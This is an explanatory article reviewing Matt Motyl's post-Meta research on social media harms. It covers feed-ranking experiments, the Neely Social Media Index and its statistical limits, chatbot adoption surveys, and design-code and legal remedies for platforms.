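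The results for the individual alternatives are more useful for judging Motyl's documents. Moving constructive posts up and toxic ones down reduced polarization significantly. Only moving constructive posts up did not, although the two versions did not differ significantly. Adding news from reliable sources worked about as well as the combined version, without pushing hostile posts down. Hostile posts therefore seem to be part of the problem, but removing them isn't the only way to reduce polarization.

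There is better evidence for the earlier steps. Motyl told the BBC that toxic content causes more engagement, and a field experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, cited by Stray and colleagues, found the same. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli and colleagues asked Twitter users how they felt after reading individual tweets. Tweets selected by the engagement-based algorithm tended to leave users with a worse view of their political opponents than tweets from a newest-first feed did. Nobody has shown that these momentary reactions accumulate into a lasting change.

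Stray's experiment also tested whether protecting people from harmful content reduces engagement with a platform, as Motyl says it commonly does. With the alternative rankings, people spent about 22 seconds less per day on Facebook but 19 seconds more on X. The loss on Facebook is trivial for any one person, but across billions of users it would mean a lot of lost advertising. That could make a product team reluctant to approve a safety feature even if nobody on the team wanted people to be angry.

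## What has he done at the Integrity Institute and the Neely Center?

After leaving Meta in 2023, Motyl took posts at two organizations outside the industry. The Integrity Institute is a professional community for people who do integrity work. Its founders, Jeff Allen and Sahar Massachi, had both worked at Facebook, according to the institute's *Meet Our Founders*. The Neely Center for Ethical Leadership and Decision Making is part of the University of Southern California's Marshall School of Business and studies social media, AI and immersive technology such as virtual reality.

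Motyl's biographies differ on his post at the Integrity Institute. The Institute's *Former Resident Fellows* page lists him as a 2023 Visiting Fellow, one of 16 members who volunteered for six months from that July. His Tech Policy Press biography gives his title as Resident Fellow, which at the Institute is a paid, full-time job of three to twelve months. He may have held both posts, one after the other. In April 2025 he still described himself as an Institute fellow, but his undated Georgetown biography mentions only the Neely Center, so it is unclear whether he is still at the Institute. He was a Senior Advisor at the Neely Center in 2023, and the center still called him that in April 2025.

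Motyl's job as a Visiting Fellow at the Neely Center was to help build its main survey project, the Neely Social Media Index, and he then did most of the public analysis. Ravi Iyer, his longtime collaborator and the center's managing director, led the project. Nathanael Fast, a management professor, directs the center. The archive of *Designing Tomorrow*, the Psychology of Technology Institute's newsletter, has 14 posts about the center's surveys that Motyl wrote or co-wrote between October 2023 and April 2025.

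### The case against cutting safety staff

Social media companies laid off thousands of safety specialists in 2023. Motyl and Ellingson (2024) argued in *The Unbearably High Cost of Cutting Trust & Safety Corners* that this was bad business, because harmful content exposes companies to fines and lawsuits and drives away advertisers and, eventually, users. Glenn Ellingson had worked with Facebook's civic integrity engineers through the 2020 election.

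Some of their evidence is weak. The largest fines they cite, $5 billion in the United States and $1.3 billion in Europe, were for privacy violations, so they show little about the cost of cutting staff who handle abuse. X, formerly Twitter, had lost at least 55% of its advertising revenue since Elon Musk bought it and laid off safety staff, but advertisers may have been reacting to the conspiracy theories Musk himself had spread.

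Their best evidence comes from experiments at Meta, where researchers withheld algorithmic protections against harmful content from some users for at least two years. Many of those users became less active or quit, while the users with the strongest protections became more active over time. Motyl told the BBC that toxic content increases engagement, but these results suggest the increase doesn't last. If so, a product team that judges a safety feature after a few weeks would see engagement drop and miss the later gain. However, the experiments tested software protections, which a company could in principle keep running with fewer people.

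### Asking users what happened to them

Motyl and Ellingson also cited polls in which nearly a third of Facebook and X users had recently seen content they considered bad for the world. The Neely Social Media Index includes direct questions about this. Its respondents come from the Understanding America Study, a nationally representative panel run by the University of Southern California. Because the university surveys the same people repeatedly, researchers can connect their answers about social media with their answers about health or income in other studies.

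The first wave ran from March 2 to May 7, 2023, and had 1,965 respondents. USC Marshall's *Neely Center Introduces First-of-its-Kind Social Media Index* promised new data every month, but there had been only six waves by January 2025. In each one, people said which services they used, and then answered four questions about the past 28 days on each service:

- Did they witness or experience something that affected them negatively?
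- Did they see content they considered bad for the world, such as misleading, hateful or needlessly divisive material?
- Did they experience a meaningful connection with others?
- Did they learn something useful or important?

Meta had been privately asking its users similar questions in its Tracking Reach of Integrity Problems Survey (TRIPS). *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents* (Bejar, 2023) made some details public. Arturo Béjar was a Facebook engineering director who later returned to Instagram as a consultant.

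| | TRIPS | Neely Social Media Index |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | Meta | A university center |
| Services covered | Meta's own | 16 widely used services from many companies |
| Period asked about | 7 days | 28 days |
| Subject | Specific problems, such as bullying, nudity or fake accounts | Any negative experience, plus two kinds of positive one |
| Results | Internal | Public |

Both surveys catch harms that prevalence misses. Meta defines prevalence as the estimated share of all content views that were views of content that broke Meta's own rules. In a 2021 email to Mark Zuckerberg, Béjar described a stranger telling his 16-year-old daughter, who had posted about cars, to "get back to the kitchen." The comment upset her but did not come close to breaking Instagram's rules, so a measure of rule-breaking content would not count it. He wrote that 51% of Instagram users reported a bad or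 harmful experience in the past week. Only 1% of those users reported it to the company, and Instagram removed the content in 2% of those cases.

TRIPS still reflected the company's priorities. An internal Instagram document reproduced by the Molly Rose Foundation describes TRIPS as focused on experiences that violate policy, and staff created a broader survey to cover the rest. The Neely questions are broader still, but the answers are less useful to an engineer. If 20% of a platform's users report something negative, an engineer can't tell from that result whether to fix the comments, the ads or the direct messages.

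Meta also has an advantage over any outside survey because it can run experiments. The TRIPS team wanted product teams to change a feature for some users and compare their survey answers with everyone else's. The Neely Center can only observe what happens after a company changes something for everybody.

### What the index has found

Motyl's most recent analysis, *Social Media Experiences Across Nearly 2 Years Since Launching the Social Media Index* (2025), compares the first wave with the sixth, which ran from October 2024 to January 2025. In the sixth wave, X had the highest share of users who saw content they considered bad for the world, at 33%, followed by Facebook at 25%. In the first wave, the figures were 31.3% and 27.7%, according to the Neely Center's *Social Media Index*. No service's share changed by a statistically significant amount.

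Positive experiences changed more. The share of Reddit users who had learned something useful rose by 19.6 percentage points, level with YouTube's 50.9%. The share reporting a meaningful connection rose by 11.6 points on WhatsApp and 6.7 on FaceTime. Significantly fewer users of Nextdoor, a social network for neighbors, reported a negative personal experience than in 2023.

These results don't fit easily with Motyl and Ellingson's warning. Iyer had hoped the index would signal when cuts to safety staff were hurting users, but after a period of heavy layoffs Motyl found more improvements than declines. He thinks pressure from advertisers, lawsuits and regulators probably helped, though he says he can't isolate the cause. X had also cut much of its safety staff before the first survey, so the baseline may already have included any damage there. The index better supports the prediction that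 users would leave, since X lost more than a quarter of its monthly US adult users in under two years.

Those departures make X's steady 33% harder to interpret. If the people who had the worst time on X were the most likely to quit, the figure could hold steady while the platform got worse for those who stayed. Growth makes Reddit's results harder to interpret too. Its share of US adults grew by 39.6% over the period, to 15.5%, and Motyl suggests a deal with Google may have sent more people there. Someone who arrives from a search engine with a question is likely to say they learned something, even if Reddit itself hasn't changed.

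In July 2024 Motyl reported that the overall rate of meaningful connection online had been stable for 15 months. But the gap between the most and least educated groups had grown from 27.8 to 34.2 points, according to the Psychology of Technology Institute. The least educated had become less likely to report such connections, and the most educated had become more likely to.

In April 2025 he returned to his old academic subject with an analysis of users' politics. Fast (2025) reports in *Neely Ethics and Tech Update* that between 24% and 29% of US adults held extreme political identities throughout the two years, that Discord and Reddit leaned liberal, and that X's users had become more conservative. X could have changed because liberals left, because conservatives joined or because people who stayed changed their minds. Motyl's study of Americans moving between zip codes had the same ambiguity.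 Surveying the same panel of people about their politics before and after they leave a platform is a much better way to resolve it.

### How much weight the numbers can bear

The index relies on people's own reports, and over 28 days they will forget some bad experiences and misdate others. TRIPS partly addressed misdating by letting people answer "yes, but more than 7 days ago", so that they wouldn't report an older experience as recent.

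People also disagree about what is bad for the world. Two users could see the same post about immigration and only one of them would count it as bad. That is acceptable in a survey of experience, but the 33% figure for X therefore doesn't measure how much false or hateful material is on X.

Comparisons between platforms are less reliable than comparisons over time. Someone who reads political arguments on X every day has far more chances to see something objectionable than someone who opens LinkedIn twice a month, yet each counts as one user. The two may also differ in age, politics and what they find upsetting. Still, X's poor ranking isn't limited to the United States, since Motyl again found the highest rates of negative experiences on X and Facebook in a separate survey of Polish adults.

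Sample size matters too, because only some respondents use any given service. Suppose 400 respondents use a platform and 30% of them report a bad experience. If they are a simple random sample of its users, the 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.045

That is about 4.5 percentage points either way, so the true figure probably lies between 25.5% and 34.5%. The margin on a change is larger, because both waves contain error. With two separate samples of 400, a fall from 30% to 25% would be within the margin of about 6 points. Surveying the same people again usually narrows the margin, but it can still be large for small platforms. For example, the share of Nextdoor users who learned something useful rose by 7.9 points, which was within the margin of 8.1.

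Some of the significant changes Motyl reports may also be due to chance, a risk he knows well from his work on replicability. Sixteen services and four questions make 64 comparisons, and about three would look significant by chance at the usual threshold. He reports roughly a dozen significant changes, so chance is unlikely to explain them all. Reddit's steady gain across every wave is convincing, but Nextdoor's improvement, the only significant change in negative personal experiences, needs confirmation.

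### Chatbots

The Neely Center used the same panel to track AI use. In *Tracking Chat-Based AI Tool Adoption, Uses, and Experiences*, Motyl, Narang and Fast (2024) reported that the share of US adults who had used a tool such as ChatGPT rose from just over 10% in spring 2023 to 18% that October. The October survey had 9,936 respondents. Jimmy Narang was a postdoctoral researcher at the center.

Two-thirds of users had tried a chatbot out of curiosity, and 36.8% had used one for work. Only 4% were looking for help with their mental health, and 5%, or just under 1% of all US adults, were looking for social connection, although some people may not have wanted to admit to that. Most users (83%) found the tools at least somewhat useful, and 51% found them at least somewhat harmful. The post's closing summary presents the second figure as half of all US adults, but the percentages are for users,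 who were less than a fifth of the population.

These figures date from the early days of chatbots. The Pew Research Center (2026) found that by February 2026 about half of US adults reported using chatbots, and that more Americans expect AI to affect them badly than well. The Neely Center's AI index page still shows its 2023 results.

The center has since surveyed the public on a narrower AI topic, its use in schools. Fast helped survey more than 1,800 American households in summer 2024. Most parents either didn't know whether their children were using generative AI or assumed they weren't, and they said schools told them little about it. More educated parents were generally more supportive of it. More data should follow from a five-year, $4 million program that the Neely Center announced in January 2026. Fast and Iyer lead the program, which includes new AI and social media indices.

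### From measuring harm to redesigning products

The Neely Center also has a design code for social media, which gives companies nine recommendations about features and defaults and leaves others to decide which posts to remove. It recommends that platforms rank posts by users' judgments of quality instead of by predicted engagement. The center also proposes stronger privacy settings, limits on heavy use and openness about product experiments.

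Iyer argues for this approach because moderation can't catch everything harmful. A platform that demotes hate speech will miss what he calls "fear speech", which frightens people about another group without openly abusing it and can do as much damage. Nobody can define every such tactic in advance, but if the ranking system stops rewarding posts for provoking a reaction, publishers have less reason to write provocative posts of any kind. Facebook's researchers described the same incentive problem in the documents Motyl gave the BBC.

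A 2024 Minnesota law that draws on the code requires platforms to disclose how their algorithms prioritize posts and what their experiments on users found. Motyl says he ran such experiments at Meta. In a September 2025 update, Fast adds that the code informed child-protection laws in Vermont and Nebraska and a regulation in Indonesia. These are the center's own accounts of its influence, and passing a law based on the code doesn't guarantee that users' experiences will improve.

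Motyl's clearest contribution to the design work is *Better Feeds*, a report from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy center at Georgetown University. The institute's page on Motyl lists him as one of 16 authors, along with Iyer, Allen and Jonathan Stray, who ran the feed experiment on Facebook, Reddit and X. The names are in alphabetical order, so the order doesn't show who wrote what. *Better Feeds* recommends detailed disclosure of how feeds work, better user choices and defaults, and assessments of a feed's long-term effects. Motyl and Ellingson explain in their article that the long term matters because the benefits of Meta's protections appeared only after users had lived with them for a while.

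In May 2026 the Neely Center, the Knight-Georgetown Institute and a legal group called Tech Justice Law published *Designing Technology Remedies* (Chapman, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), which advises judges on what to require when a social media or chatbot company loses a case. The advice is based on a review of nearly 100 earlier remedies, including tobacco settlements and privacy orders. Iyer is the only author from the Neely Center. Motyl is neither an author nor among the people thanked.

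The question had become urgent because plaintiffs were starting to win. A New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers and endangering children, and a California jury had awarded $6 million against Meta and Google over one user's social media addiction. Character.AI and Google had settled the first lawsuit against a chatbot company. Chapman and colleagues argue that companies this rich can absorb damages, so courts should also order changes to their products. They recommend banning unsafe features, giving users better ways to report harm, and appointing a senior compliance officer with authority across the company. Such an officer could help with the power imbalance Motyl described in the launch of Reels.

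They also want independent user surveys and "universal holdout" experiments, in which a company withholds its product changes from a small group of users and compares them with everyone else. These experiments would give outsiders the comparison that the Neely index lacks. The authors have a stake in these proposals, however. The Neely Center runs surveys like the ones it wants courts to order, and Tech Justice Law represents people suing chatbot companies.

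The most serious objection to regulating platform design in the United States is the First Amendment. The government can't tell a newspaper what to put on its front page. Platforms can argue that ranking a feed is the same kind of editorial choice, so a law against ranking by engagement is a law about speech. Courts also dismissed many earlier cases under Section 230, the law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

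The Neely Center replies that a feed has expressive parts, such as removing posts that a company finds hateful, and functional parts, such as predicting which video will keep a 13-year-old watching at midnight. It argues that the functional parts express very little and that the state can regulate them like any other product feature. A federal judge in California drew a similar distinction when he upheld most of a state law that bars "addictive feeds" for minors without a parent's consent. Briefs in the case had cited the center's research.

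This reply works well for notifications, time limits and feeds that respond only to a user's past behavior. It is weaker for the design code's own proposal that platforms reward quality. Somebody has to define quality, and if a law defines it, the government is influencing which speech people see. Letting each user define quality would reduce the problem, and *Better Feeds* tends toward this approach by emphasizing user choice.
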